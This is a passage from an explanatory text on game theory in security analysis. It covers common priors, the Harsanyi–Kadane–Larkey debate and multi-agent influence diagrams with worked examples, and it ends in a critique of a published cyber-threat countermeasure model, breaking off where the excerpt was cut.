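where a\*(t_A) is what an attacker of type t_A does and u_D is her payoff. The same condition applies to the attacker with the roles exchanged. Strategies may also randomise, in which case the payoffs are averages. Harsanyi showed that, given a common prior, any game of incomplete information can take this form, and that its equilibria correspond to those of the original game.

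Players with a common prior can disagree only if they have different information. Suppose neither side has private information about whether a missile shield works, but the Defender gives it a 90% chance of working, the attacker gives it 10%, and each knows the other's estimate. No common prior could produce both estimates. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) shows that testing for a common prior means checking whether a system of equations has a solution, and that it sometimes has none.

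### An attacker who may be shielded

Adding attacker types can show how uncertain the Defender can be about the attacker before her threat stops working. Vonk and colleagues give a Bayesian version of their game in which the attacker may be protected against retaliation, but it reverses the signs of some payoffs, so this example uses the original table. With probability w, the attacker is shielded and gets 0 instead of −1,000 if he attacks and the Defender follows through. All other payoffs stay the same, including her loss of 1,000. Both players know w, but only the attacker knows whether he is shielded.

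A shielded attacker always attacks. Against a committed Defender he gets 0 by attacking and −1 by staying away, and against a bluffer he gets 1 and 0. An ordinary attacker still stays away if he expects her to follow through. If he does stay away, her expected payoffs are

- Follow through: −1000w + (1 − w) = 1 − 1001w
- Bluff: −w

Following through is at least as good when 1 − 1001w ≥ −w, or when w is at most 0.001.

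| w | Follow through | Bluff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.0005 | 0.4995 | −0.0005 |
| 0.001 | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| 0.002 | −1.002 | −0.002 |

Above the threshold, the equilibrium in which the Defender follows through disappears, leaving only the one that is worse for her. Shielded attackers alone make an attack too likely for her to risk a war, so she bluffs whatever ordinary attackers do. Ordinary attackers can work this out, so they attack too. When w is 0.002, the attacker is shielded only one time in 500, but an attack is certain and the Defender gets −1.

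The threshold for w is 1/L, where L is her own loss from war, so the worse the war she threatens, the smaller the w that undermines her threat. Letting the attacker see her commitment helps only a little. If she openly bluffs, every type attacks and she gets −1, so following through is worthwhile as long as 1 − 1001w is at least −1. That raises the limit on w from 0.001 to just under 0.002. No expert could credibly tell those two probabilities apart for an attacker whose defences are secret, yet the advice depends on whether w is above or below the limit.

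Even if the Defender judges w correctly, she can do badly when the attacker is wrong about her estimate. Suppose she puts w at 0.0005, but an ordinary attacker thinks she puts it at 0.01. He expects her to be bluffing, so he attacks. If she is unaware of his mistake and expects ordinary attackers to stay away, she follows through, and both lose 1,000. Harsanyi's framework can represent this kind of mistake only by adding more types and requiring the players to share a prior over those too.

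In security problems, it is hard to see how attackers and defenders would come to share a common prior. Rios, Rios Insua and Banks, in *One-Sided Decision Support for Competitive Bidding*, object that even in a simple sealed-bid auction, bidders would have to disclose their true beliefs about each other's valuations. Attackers and defenders have stronger reasons than bidders to hide such beliefs. Game theorists have developed methods that do not need a common prior, but *Insider threat modeling* (2019), which applies adversarial risk analysis to threats from within an organisation, reports that they "have not caught on". The rationale for assuming a common prior is that two rational people with exactly the same information might be expected to reach the same probabilities. But a terrorist group and a government have never had the same information, and assuming that they once did does not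 tell an analyst what those probabilities are.

### Kadane and Larkey against Harsanyi

In *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, Kadane and Larkey (1982) give a more radical response, arguing that the Defender does not need an equilibrium at all. In a game played once, they argue, the only opinion relevant to her choice is her opinion of what her opponent will do. Her views on what he believes about her, and on what he believes she believes, matter only through her forecast of his action. Once she has averaged over them to make that forecast, she can ignore them.

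In the simultaneous deterrence game, this means the Defender follows through if she thinks the probability of an attack is below 0.001 and bluffs if she thinks it is higher. If the attacker can see her choice, she needs two probabilities, one for each choice he might see, as in the fuel depot case. The number of equilibria does not matter in either case.

The drawback is that the two players' forecasts need not be consistent with each other. Suppose each thinks there is one chance in 10,000 that the other will hold firm. She follows through and he attacks. Both have maximised expected utility, but the resulting war is not an equilibrium of the game. Kadane and Larkey accepted this possibility. *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium*, a later philosophical discussion, reports their view that whether other players are rational is an empirical question, just as what those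 players want is, and that no principle of Bayesian rationality dictates how to forecast their choices.

Harsanyi replied in the same journal, in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*. He argued that if players are rational and expect each other to be rational, Kadane and Larkey ignored that information. They told each player to maximise expected utility without "the slightest hint of how to choose these subjective probabilities". He added that game theory can help players form reasonable expectations even when they do not expect complete rationality.

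Harsanyi's information helps more in some games than in others. In the original deterrence game it helps very little. Each option is a best response to something the other player might rationally do, so all four cells remain possible even if both players are rational and both know it. But when w is above 0.001 and both players know that too, the same assumption determines what each player does in three steps: a shielded attacker attacks, so the Defender bluffs, so an ordinary attacker also attacks. A Defender who relied instead on a long record of ordinary attackers staying away would wrongly expect them to stay away again.

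*Two Applications of Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Wang, 2011) quotes a related objection from the game theorist Roger Myerson. To forecast the attacker's choice, the Defender will naturally imagine herself in his place. But he too must forecast her choice before he can choose, so she has to solve both players' problems at once. This difficulty arises in a simultaneous game, but it largely disappears when he sees her choice first, because he then doesn't need to forecast it. And in the simultaneous deterrence game, equilibrium analysis gives three answers. Myerson's argument is a good reason for her to consider how she looks to the attacker, but it doesn't show that an equilibrium will predict what he does.

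In their reply to Harsanyi, Kadane and Larkey proposed using an empirically supported psychological theory to forecast what opponents will do. Harsanyi had allowed for such a theory when the opponent might be irrational, and they answered that most opponents are irrational. A year later, in *The Confusion of Is and Ought in Game Theoretic Contexts* (1983), they called three decades of game theory "cumulatively useless", both for advising people in conflicts and for predicting what those people do. Martin Shubik, also a game theorist, granted that they had raised good questions but said that replacing a game with a separate decision problem for each player "solves no problems, it slurs over them".

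Shubik later divided game theory into formal mathematics, applications to specific problems, and "conversational" game theory, which is general advice on how to think strategically. He thought the applications had modest worth and rated the conversational kind much more highly. The payoffs of 1 and −1000 in the deterrence game are not measurements, so the table is no basis for deciding whether to threaten a war. The game is useful as conversational game theory, because a Defender who has worked through it will ask whether the attacker can see her commitment and whether she could go back on it.

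### Advice for one side, description of the other

Howard Raiffa, who helped found decision analysis, proposed that the analyst give the Defender prescriptive advice on how to serve her own aims. That advice would rest on a descriptive forecast of what the attacker will probably do, however foolish. In standard game theory, the analyst instead works out what each player should do if both are what Raiffa called "impeccably rational, supersmart people" (quoted in Tsay and Bazerman, 2009, *A Decision-Making Perspective to Negotiation*).

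Raiffa was writing mainly about negotiation. His memoir, *Decision Analysis* (Raiffa, 2002), gives the example of a negotiator deciding whether to keep talking or break off. She faces an individual decision in a game-like setting and has to make it without knowing what the others will do. The split between advising one party and describing the other suits the Defender's problem, because the Defender is the analyst's client and can explain her values, while the attacker will not explain his. It is also compatible with Harsanyi's point, since a description of the attacker may include that he is rational and has thought about the Defender.

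Smith and von Winterfeldt (2004) write in *Decision Analysis in Management Science* that most researchers in decision analysis had come to prefer this asymmetric approach. They are not neutral, since both are decision analysts and von Winterfeldt later co-wrote the defence of DHS's method, but they set out Harsanyi's and Shubik's objections in full.

Tsay and Bazerman review some of the evidence that the descriptive half needs. People playing games with simultaneous moves often act as if their own choice could control the other player's. A Defender who made this mistake might follow through in secret and expect that to keep the attacker away. Negotiators are also overconfident. In one class of business students, 68% predicted that their results would fall in the top quarter. If attackers are overconfident too, more of them will attack than their true prospects justify. But these findings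 aren't enough to estimate the probability that a particular attacker will call a particular bluff, and in the deterrence game the Defender needs to know whether that probability is above or below one in a thousand.

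## Multi-agent influence diagrams, or games drawn and solved as networks

The deterrence game has two decisions and no chance events, so it fits in a small table. Most security problems also involve alarms that may fail, damage that varies, and players who each see only part of what has happened. Game theorists usually write such a game as a tree that branches at every decision and chance event, with the players' payoffs at its tips. Like an event tree, it doubles in size with every yes-or-no stage. Koller and Milch's multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) gives games the compactness of a Bayesian network, and its arrows also show which decisions an analyst can solve separately.

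### Two neighbours and a tree

Koller and Milch introduce MAIDs with a dispute between neighbours. Alice is considering building a patio, which would be worth more to her if a tree in Bob's yard did not block her view of the ocean. She can poison the tree, which may make it sick. Bob cannot tell whether she has poisoned it, but he can see whether it is sick, and he can pay for a tree doctor to improve its chance of surviving the winter. Alice then decides whether to build, knowing whether a doctor came but not how the tree is. The example has the parts of a security problem: a covert attack, an ambiguous symptom, a costly defence, and an attacker who watches how the defender responds.

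In a MAID, each decision node and each utility node belongs to one player. Arrows into chance and utility nodes show dependence, as in a Bayesian network, but an arrow into a decision node means that the player making the decision already knows the value of the node the arrow comes from. Utility nodes have no outgoing arrows, and a player's payoff is the sum of their own utility nodes.

| Node | Kind | Parents |
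|---|---|---|
| Poison | Alice's decision | None |
| Sick | Chance | Poison |
| Doctor | Bob's decision | Sick |
| Dead | Chance | Sick, Doctor |
| Patio | Alice's decision | Poison, Doctor |
| Cost of poison | Alice's utility | Poison |
| Value of patio | Alice's utility | Patio, Dead |
| Doctor's fee | Bob's utility | Doctor |
| Loss of tree | Bob's utility | Dead |

Koller and Milch give the example without numbers. These are invented:

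- The tree falls sick with probability 0.5 if Alice poisons it and 0.1 if she doesn't.
- A sick tree dies with probability 0.8 without a doctor and 0.4 with one. A healthy tree survives.
- Losing the tree costs Bob 100, and the doctor costs him 30.
- The poison costs Alice 3. After building costs, a patio is worth 60 to her if the tree dies and −20 if it survives.

### From decision rules to expected utilities

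Since decision rules have the form of probability tables, the analyst can write one into every decision node. No decisions then remain, and the MAID is an ordinary Bayesian network. Each player's expected utility then comes from standard inference. For player i and a complete set of rules σ,

EU_i(σ) = Σ_U Σ_pa P_σ(pa) × U(pa)

where U runs over the player's utility nodes and pa over the possible values of each node's parents.

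Suppose Alice poisons the tree, Bob calls the doctor only if it is sick, and Alice builds only if the doctor comes. The tree falls sick with probability 0.5, so she also builds with probability 0.5. The probability that she builds and the tree dies is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and the probability that she builds and it survives is 0.3. Her expected utility is −3 + (0.2 × 60) − (0.3 × 20) = 3, and Bob's is −(0.5 × 30) − (0.2 × 100) = −35.

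To find out whether these rules form a Nash equilibrium, the analyst could list every strategy. Alice has two options for the poison. Her rule for the patio must cover four situations (poison or not, doctor or not), so there are 16 possible patio rules and she has 32 strategies in all. Bob has four strategies, so the payoff table would have 128 cells. That is manageable, but each extra yes-or-no fact that Alice could see before building would square the number of possible patio rules.

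### Strategic relevance

Koller and Milch avoid the table by asking what a player must know about the other decisions to make one decision well. A decision D *strategically relies* on another decision D′ if changing the rule at D′ can change the best rule at D.

Alice's choice about the patio relies on Bob's rule, even though she sees whether the doctor comes. If Bob calls the doctor only for a sick tree, she can infer from a visit that the tree is sick, and so will die with probability 0.4. Building is the better choice when that probability is above 0.25, so she builds. If Bob called the doctor every autumn, she would learn nothing about the tree from a visit. A poisoned tree would then die with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and she would do better not to build.

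Bob does not rely on either of Alice's decisions. Once he sees that the tree is sick, the cause doesn't change the tree's chances of survival, and her patio doesn't affect him.

Koller and Milch also give a test for this that uses only the arrows, called s-reachability. To test whether D relies on D′, the analyst adds an imaginary extra parent to D′, which stands for the choice of rule there. The question is whether information could travel from this parent to the parents of some utility node that belongs to D's owner and lies downstream of D, given that the owner knows D and its parents. Information can travel along arrows in either direction, under two conditions:

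- Where two arrows on the path meet head to head, it passes only if the player knows that node or something downstream of it.
- At every other node on the way, it passes only if the player does not know that node.

For the patio decision, one path runs from the imaginary parent into Doctor, back up to Sick, and down to Dead, which is a parent of Alice's patio utility. This path is open because Alice knows Doctor, where the arrows meet head to head, and does not know Sick. Patio therefore relies on Doctor. To test whether Bob's decision relies on Poison, the analyst follows the path from Poison to Sick, where it stops because Bob knows Sick.

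If no path is open, D does not rely on D′ whatever the numbers are, while an open path means that D relies on D′ for at least some choice of numbers. The test therefore never misses a dependence, but it may report one that makes no difference in a particular case. Testing every pair of decisions takes time that grows only with the square of the number of nodes.

The results form a relevance graph, whose nodes are the decisions. Koller and Milch draw an arrow from each decision to the ones it relies on, though the arrows run the opposite way in some other papers. In the neighbours' graph, which has no cycles, Poison points to Doctor and Patio, and Patio points to Doctor.

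### Solving the game piece by piece

Without cycles, the analyst can solve one decision at a time, starting with the one that relies on no other.

1. **Doctor.** If the tree is sick, calling the doctor costs Bob 30 + (0.4 × 100) = 70 on average, and not calling costs him 80, so he calls. If it is healthy, he saves the fee.
2. **Patio.** Bob's rule is now in the network. If the doctor comes, building is worth (0.4 × 60) − (0.6 × 20) = 12 to Alice, so she builds. If he doesn't, the tree is healthy and a patio would lose her 20.
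3. **Poison.** Poisoning the tree gives Alice (0.5 × 12) − 3 = 3. Leaving it alone gives her 0.1 × 12 = 1.2, so she poisons it.

These are the rules from the earlier calculation, so they form an equilibrium. Finding it took seven comparisons: two for Bob, four for the patio and one for the poison. Ordinary backward induction could not have started, because no later part of the game tree is self-contained when Bob doesn't know whether Alice used poison and Alice doesn't know whether the tree is sick.

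The diagram also makes it easy to change who knows what. Suppose Bob can hide the doctor's visit, which removes the arrow from Doctor to Patio. A poisoned tree still dies with probability 0.2, but Alice can no longer tell the promising cases from the others, so she never builds. Poisoning the tree would then waste 3, so she doesn't do it. Bob's expected loss falls from 35 to 7. He gains by hiding his defence because Alice would learn from seeing it that her attack had worked, whereas the Defender at the fuel depot gained by letting the attacker see her guards.

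Many relevance graphs do have cycles, so Koller and Milch's general algorithm works with groups of decisions that rely on one another, directly or through other decisions:

1. Give every decision an arbitrary rule in which each option has some positive probability.
2. Draw the relevance graph and collect the decisions into groups.
3. Pick a group that relies on no other unsolved group. Treat every decision outside it as a chance node that follows its current rule.
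4. Convert what remains into a small game tree, find an equilibrium with a standard solver, and write the resulting rules into the network.
5. Repeat until every group has a solution.

The arbitrary rules from the first step do no harm, because the group being solved never relies on a decision that still has an arbitrary rule. Koller and Milch prove that the final set of rules is a Nash equilibrium of the whole game if every player has perfect recall, meaning that no player forgets their earlier choices or what they knew when making them.

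### Thirty-four landowners on a road

Koller and Milch measured the savings on a game in which builders lay a road from north to south and people own plots on both sides of it. When the road reaches a plot, its owner chooses one of three types of building. The owner knows how suitable the land is and what stands on the two plots just to the north, one on each side of the road. The payoff also depends on what is built across the road and to the south, which the owner can't yet see.

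With four owners, the game tree has 6,561 tips. Each of the last two owners may face 27 situations and so has 3²⁷ deterministic rules, about 7.6 trillion. A table of every combination of strategies would have 3⁶⁰ entries, or roughly 4 × 10²⁸, which is more than any computer could store.

In the relevance graph, each owner relies on the owner across the road and the one to the south. The owner to the north doesn't matter, because that building is already visible. So the groups are pairs of facing plots, and the algorithm solves the southernmost pair first. Koller and Milch solved a game with 34 owners, whose game tree would have had 3⁶⁸ leaves, in about an hour and 21 minutes on 2001 hardware. The running time grew polynomially with the number of plots.

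The road is a favourable case because no group contains more than two decisions, however long the road is. The result shows how much work an analyst saves when most players affect only their neighbours, but it is not evidence that 34-player games are generally easy to solve.

Players may also observe things they can safely ignore. Milch and Koller later looked for cases where an analyst can delete an arrow into a decision node and every equilibrium of the smaller model is still an equilibrium of the original. Such deletions reduce the number of possible rules exponentially. If a landowner could ignore one of three observations, the number of situations would fall from 27 to 9, and the number of rules from 7.6 trillion to 19,683.

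### Cycles, several equilibria and forgetful players

The algorithm saves no computation when all the decisions belong to one group. This happens in the simultaneous deterrence game, where the Defender and the Attacker each need to know what the other will do, so the algorithm passes the whole game to the solver unchanged. Decisions can depend on each other in this way even when one player sees the other's move. In Koller and Milch's example, one player looks at a card and bets, and the other sees only the bet. The second player needs to know the first's betting rule to work out what the bet reveals about the card, and the first needs to know how the second will respond. An attacker who tries to infer a site's value from its visible guards would be in the second player's position. Koller and Milch named the search for usable structure inside such groups as the most pressing open question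 about their algorithm.

A group may also have several equilibria. The solver returns one and uses it to solve the remaining groups. Suppose the Defender could avoid the deterrence game by making a concession, for a payoff of −0.5. She should refuse if the attacker will back down in the game, which gives her 1, and concede if she will be the one to back down, which gives her −1. The advice therefore depends on which equilibrium the solver returns. An analyst can list all the equilibria instead, but must then choose among them on other grounds.

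The third difficulty is forgetfulness, which matters for security because a team whose members share the same aims but cannot communicate is equivalent to one player who forgets. Suppose the Defender has two patrols that cannot communicate, and each must go to the north or south gate. The attacker picks a gate, and the patrols stop him only if both are there. If each patrol tosses its own coin, they stop him a quarter of the time. Against an attacker who is equally likely to try either gate, the Defender would do better to send both patrols to the same gate, which stops him half the time. But if she always sends both north, he goes south, and if she then switches both to the south, he goes north. When each patrol has a separate decision rule, this game has no equilibrium.

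An equilibrium does exist if the Defender tosses a single coin and sends both patrols to the gate it selects. John Nash's theorem, which guarantees that every finite game has an equilibrium, lets each player coordinate its own random choices in this way. A MAID does not, because each decision rule randomises independently. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) gives conditions under which an equilibrium in separate rules must exist. Perfect recall is enough, but so is the weaker condition of sufficient recall, which requires only that no player's own decisions form a cycle in the relevance graph. The Defender's two patrol decisions fail this condition because each relies on the other.

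### Subgames inside a network

Koller and Milch's theory covered only Nash equilibria, some of which rest on empty threats. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) defined subgames for MAIDs so that analysts could exclude those equilibria. A MAID subgame is a set of nodes that includes every node relevant to the decisions in it, including chance and utility nodes, according to an extended version of the s-reachability test. It also includes every node on a directed path between any two of its nodes. Subgame perfection requires a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, as it does in a game tree.

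Some games have more subgames as MAIDs than as trees. In one of their examples, a worker who is either hard-working or lazy decides whether to go to university, and a firm that sees only whether the worker has a degree decides whether to make an offer. In one version, the firm cares about the degree itself, not the worker's temperament. Suppose the firm gains 3 by hiring a graduate, loses 2 by hiring anyone else, and gets 0 by hiring nobody. A job is worth 5 to the worker, and university costs 1 or 2. In one Nash equilibrium, the firm hires nobody and nobody goes to university. The firm's refusal to hire graduates is an empty threat, because it would gain 3 by hiring one.

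On the game tree, subgame perfection doesn't exclude this equilibrium. The firm does not know the worker's temperament, so no self-contained part of the tree begins with its decision. In the MAID, no arrow runs from temperament to the firm's payoff, so the firm's decision and that payoff form a subgame. The refusal is not optimal in that subgame, so the only equilibrium left is the one in which the firm hires graduates and everyone goes to university. A MAID does not help with the deterrence game in which a spy sometimes misreports the Defender's choice, because the attacker's payoff depends directly on that choice, which he cannot see.

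Hammond and colleagues also added a stricter requirement, trembling-hand perfection, under which a player's rule must remain a best response when the others make mistakes with some tiny probability. They apply it to two governments deciding whether to launch cyberattacks on each other. Mutual attack and mutual restraint are both equilibria, but only mutual attack meets the stricter requirement. If the other side never attacks, a government does equally well either way, so even the slightest chance of an accidental attack makes attacking the better choice. This result depends on that exact tie. If a government did even slightly worse by attacking a peaceful opponent than by holding back, mutual restraint would meet the requirement too.

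In the same paper, Hammond and colleagues show how to convert a game tree into a MAID and back. Nash and trembling-hand equilibria carry over in both directions. Every subgame of the tree has a counterpart in the MAID, so a set of rules that is subgame perfect in the MAID is also subgame perfect in the tree. The reverse can fail, as the job example shows. Their open-source software uses these results and sends only the groups with cycles to a conventional game solver.

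### A message observed and a message imposed

A Bayesian network describes how quantities vary together, but this isn't always enough to predict what happens when someone interferes with one of them. Vonk and colleagues illustrate this with a MAID about deterrence messages. The Defender's military capability is strong or weak with equal probability. She knows which, and sends the Attacker an explicit or a vague message. He sees both the message and her capability, then decides whether to attack. She gets 1 if he stays away. If he attacks, she gets 0 when she is strong and −1 when she is weak. He gets −1,000 for attacking a strong Defender and 1 for attacking a weak one. We assume he gets 0 for staying away.

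In the equilibrium that Vonk and colleagues examine, the defender sends an explicit message if she is strong and a vague one if she is weak. Whatever the message, the attacker attacks if she is weak and stays away if she is strong. Anyone who sees an explicit message can therefore infer that the defender is strong and will not be attacked. Given that message, the defender's expected utility is 1.

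Now suppose her allies force her to send an explicit message whatever her capability. The message no longer carries information about her strength, so the chance that she is strong stays at one half. The attacker goes on responding to her capability. With do(·) for a value imposed from outside,

- E[U | explicit] = 1
- E[U | do(explicit)] = (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × −1) = 0

In records of past crises, an attack would follow every vague message and no explicit one. An analyst who relied on those records would recommend explicit messages, even though they have no effect. The game has eight equilibria in which nobody randomises, and in all of them a weak Defender is attacked whatever message she sends.

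The Defender would gain far more by hiding her capability. If the Attacker could not see it, he would face an even chance of losing 1,000 to gain 1. He would therefore stay away, and even a weak Defender would get 1.

### Changes that the players foresee

To calculate the effect of an imposed message, the analyst cuts the arrows into the message node and sets its value. This gives the right answer only if the remaining arrows run from causes to effects. Hammond and colleagues (2023) call a MAID a causal game if the Bayesian network it produces is causal in this sense whatever rules the players adopt.

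In a game, the effect of a change also depends on whether the players know about it when they choose their strategies. If they don't, the analyst solves the game first and then changes it, leaving everyone's decision rules as they were. This is called a post-policy intervention, and the imposed message is an example. If they do know, the analyst makes a pre-policy intervention, changing the game before solving it so that everyone adapts. To represent both in one diagram, Hammond and colleagues add a node for each decision rule and each probability table, with arrows showing which of these each player takes into account. A post-policy intervention sets one of the original nodes, and a pre-policy intervention sets one of the added ones.

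The main example is another version of the job market, in which the firm does care about temperament. Half of all workers are hard-working. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard-working applicant, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by turning a hard-working one away. Going to university lowers a hard-working person's utility by 1 and a lazy person's by 2, so the average loss is 1.5. The game has three kinds of equilibrium, and the last column of the table gives the worker's expected utility if someone forces the worker to go to university without the firm's knowledge.

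| Who goes to university | Chance the firm hires a graduate | Chance it hires a non-graduate | Worker's utility | If forced, unforeseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Any q from 0 to 1 | 1 | 5 | 5q − 1.5 |
| Half the hard-working, none of the lazy | 1 | 0.8 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Everybody | 1 | At most 0.6 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

An unforeseen change could leave the worker with anything from −1.5 to 3.5, because the firm never meets a graduate in the first equilibrium and its payoffs therefore don't determine how it would treat one. If the firm learns in advance that everyone must go to university, it knows that a degree doesn't indicate temperament. An average applicant is still worth hiring, so the firm hires everyone, and the worker gets 3.5 for certain. Hammond and colleagues also consider a lottery, known to the firm, that sends half of all workers to university at random. The firm again hires everyone,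 and the worker gets 5 − (0.5 × 1.5) = 4.25.

For a Defender, this is the difference between a secret defence and a public one. For example, fire-fighting equipment halves the chance of damage at the unguarded fuel depot. If the attacker doesn't know about it, he still attacks whenever he sees no guards. The Defender would lose 25 on average by leaving the depot unguarded, so she still pays 15 for guards and gains nothing from the equipment. If he does know, attacking is no longer worthwhile for him, so she can dismiss the guards and save 15.

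Judging a new vaccine by the attack probabilities in the 2006 bioterrorism assessment meant, in effect, assuming that terrorists would never hear of the vaccine. That assumption may be reasonable for a classified sensor, but not for a national vaccination programme. Attackers learn of many other defences after some delay. For these, an analyst can calculate the expected loss both with and without the attacker knowing about the defence, then weight the two results by how long the secret is likely to last.

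### The network compared with the game tree

The clearest advantage of the network over a game tree is its smaller size. In the road example, the number of nodes in the network grows in proportion to the number of landowners, while the tree grows exponentially. The network also makes it easier to check what each player is assumed to know. A security official can look at the arrows into the attacker's decision and judge whether the attacker would really know those things. A tree shows the same information only through links between branches that a player cannot tell apart, and the official would have to inspect those links one by one.

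Game trees are better for games in which earlier choices determine whether later ones arise. An attacker who stays home has no weapon to choose, so his branch of the tree ends. In a MAID, the weapon node is always present and needs an entry for every case, including no attack. With many such nodes, a carelessly drawn MAID can be exponentially larger than the tree. Analysts can avoid this by storing each probability table as a small tree, so that the MAID never needs more space than the game tree.

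Both forms still require estimates of the attacker's utilities and the probabilities of every chance event. The method also assumes that all players use the same network with the same numbers, which, as Hammond and colleagues acknowledge, amounts to a common prior. A MAID can show private information, such as whether an attacker is shielded against retaliation, as a chance node that only the attacker observes, but all players must still agree on its probabilities.

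How much the players need to share depends on the game. In the neighbours' dispute, Bob only needs to know what a doctor costs and how likely a sick tree is to die. His best rule stays the same even if he is completely wrong about the strength of the poison or what Alice's patio is worth to her. Alice needs to know much more, because she has to predict his rule. An analyst can use the extended relevance test to find such cases from the arrows and see whose mistaken beliefs would matter. In a game with cycles, each player has to predict the other, and errors on either side can change the outcome.

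When players hold different beliefs about the game, the analyst needs a richer model. One version, which Vonk and colleagues adapt from earlier work, gives each player private probabilities over several possible networks, along with beliefs about the other players' probabilities. It no longer assumes that all players share a single model, but experts must estimate what the attacker believes about the defender's beliefs, and few intelligence services could do that with any confidence.

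## A cyberattack on critical infrastructure, modelled as a forecast and as a game

Vonk and colleagues' paper on hybrid threats models one security problem in two ways. The first version uses an influence diagram to forecast whether the attacker will strike after each defensive measure. The second makes the attack the attacker's own decision, which turns the diagram into a MAID. The Defender's options, their costs and the damage from an attack are the same in both, so any difference in the recommended measure should come from the attack node. In the reported results, restricting the attacker's access to the Defender's markets is most often the best measure in the forecast, while sharing intelligence with allies is most often the best in the game. But the published inputs do not produce the forecast result, and the game result depends on the attacker seeing a measure that he is supposed to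 know nothing about.

*ICMCIS presentation by Maarten Vonk*, a page from The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), describes an earlier forecasting model of the same problem that used only a Bayesian network. The version with a game appeared online in a defence-modelling journal in March 2025. Vonk's doctoral thesis at Leiden University, *From inference to influence* (2026), presents the version with a game again in slightly more detail.

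Vonk and colleagues call their work the first to unify game theory with probabilistic graphical models, the family that includes Bayesian networks. This is wrong as a general claim, because Koller and Milch had combined the two by 2001, and the hybrid-threat model uses their diagrams. Wang and Neil's 2021 cybersecurity framework also put a strategic attacker into a Bayesian network. The hybrid-threat paper's reference list includes a 2012 framework by Yan, Lee and colleagues that combines a Bayesian network with a game to study denial-of-service attacks. In context, the claim may cover only hybrid threats, where it is more plausible. Vonk's thesis credits earlier research with combining causal models and game theory, and omits the claim when describing the hybrid-threat model.

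### Two states and six options

The scenario takes place during a political crisis. The Defender is a state whose intelligence services expect a large cyberattack on its power grids and ports. The attacker, another state, has already struck several similar countries and did most harm where the victim failed to detect the attack in time. Vonk and colleagues based the scenario on databases of real cyber operations, research literature and what they call "expert imagination". Experts then chose five countermeasures:

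- Intelligence sharing with allies, which helps the Defender detect an attack and identify who is behind it. The main cost is the risk that secrets reach the wrong people.
- Cyber resilience, meaning laws or partnerships that get companies and individuals to protect their own systems.
- Offensive cyber operations, which disrupt the attacker's networks or threaten to.
- Market restrictions, which keep suppliers from the hostile state out of critical infrastructure, so that the attacker faces systems he doesn't know.
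- Open messaging, in which the Defender publishes how she will respond to an attack.

The sixth option is to do nothing.

Resilience and market restrictions deter the attacker by denial, which means making an attack less likely to succeed. Open messaging relies on punishment, which means threatening retaliation. Offensive operations involve both. In the forecast version, the attacker is unaware of intelligence sharing, so it cannot deter an attack and can only limit the damage.

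### Payoffs and probabilities

The influence diagram has a decision node for the measure, followed by uncertain nodes for the attack and the damage. Vonk separates the result of the encounter, X, from what each side spends. X is negative when the Defender suffers damage. If γ is the cost of her measure and η is the attacker's cost of attacking, the payoffs are

Defender: X − γ

Attacker: −X − η

Every dollar of damage to the Defender is therefore worth a dollar to the attacker. This is a strong assumption when the attacker is a state, which may care more about intimidating a rival than about how much the damage costs.

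Damage comes in three levels. It is severe (θ₁) if the Defender fails to detect the attack and recover from it, substantial (θ₂) if she partly succeeds, and negligible (θ₃) if she succeeds. Let qᵢ be the probability of an attack after measure i, and wᵢₕ the probability that such an attack does damage at level h. Without an attack, the damage is always negligible. With damage written as a positive number, the Defender's expected loss from measure i is

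Lᵢ = γᵢ + qᵢ × (wᵢ₁θ₁ + wᵢ₂θ₂ + wᵢ₃θ₃) + (1 − qᵢ) × θ₃

A measure can reduce this loss by lowering q, the chance of an attack, or by shifting the probabilities w towards negligible damage.

### Seven junior analysts and 1,000 scenarios

No public record shows what such attacks cost or which measures prevent them, because victims rarely disclose the details. Vonk and colleagues therefore took initial estimates from the literature and showed the resulting distributions to seven junior analysts with a background in strategic studies. The analysts adjusted the parameters once, in a shortened form of a Delphi survey, in which experts normally revise their estimates over several rounds. Because they started from distributions the researchers had already drawn, their agreement is weak evidence that the numbers are right.

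Each input is a probability distribution. Severe damage averages $1,000 million with a standard deviation of $300 million, and substantial damage averages about $100 million with a standard deviation of $50 million. Costs follow similar bell curves, cut off at zero. The attack probabilities come from beta distributions, which describe uncertainty about a number between 0 and 1. The distribution for market restrictions is Be(2, 8), which has an average of 2/(2 + 8) = 0.2. Dirichlet distributions describe uncertainty about the three damage probabilities.

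A computer drew a value for every input in each of 1,000 scenarios. The table below uses the average inputs from the appendix to Vonk's thesis. Amounts are in millions of US dollars, and the last column shows the result of the formula for L.

| Measure | Cost | Chance of attack | Damage if attacked | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence sharing | 150 | 0.50 | 203 | 254 |
| No measure | 0 | 0.50 | 631 | 318 |
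| Cyber resilience | 300 | 0.33 | 222 | 377 |
| Offensive operations | 250 | 0.45 | 369 | 420 |
| Market restrictions | 400 | 0.20 | 119 | 427 |
| Open messaging | 514 | 0.17 | 631 | 622 |

The main text defines q as the probability that the attacker attacks, but the appendix describes several of the beta distributions as the probability that a measure dissuades him. The third column of the table treats all six as attack probabilities, because if Be(2, 8) were the chance of dissuasion, an attack would follow market restrictions 80% of the time and inaction only 50% of the time. Under the appendix's description, the expected loss with market restrictions would rise to 496.

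The computer also drew every input independently, which creates an inconsistency. An attacker who can't tell whether the Defender is sharing intelligence must be equally likely to attack in either case. The two probabilities have the same distribution, Be(5, 5), but in a single scenario the computer might draw 0.3 for sharing and 0.7 for doing nothing, so that sharing would appear to prevent attacks purely by chance.

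### The forecast version

For each scenario, Vonk and colleagues ranked the six options by the Defender's expected payoff. Market restrictions came first most often. Resilience consistently did well, and doing nothing came first only in "very rare draws". Open messaging and offensive operations were sometimes among the best options and sometimes among the worst, because they do little to limit the damage when deterrence fails.

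The published inputs give a different order, with intelligence sharing best on average and doing nothing second. Market restrictions come fifth, and a stronger deterrent effect could not raise their rank much. Even if they prevented every attack, they would still cost 400, while the total expected loss with intelligence sharing is 254. Costs vary between scenarios, but the standard deviation for each of these two measures is only 50, which is too small to make market restrictions the best option in more scenarios than any other.

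One possible explanation is the treatment of costs. Vonk's payoff equation subtracts them, but the optimisation problem printed in the thesis adds them:

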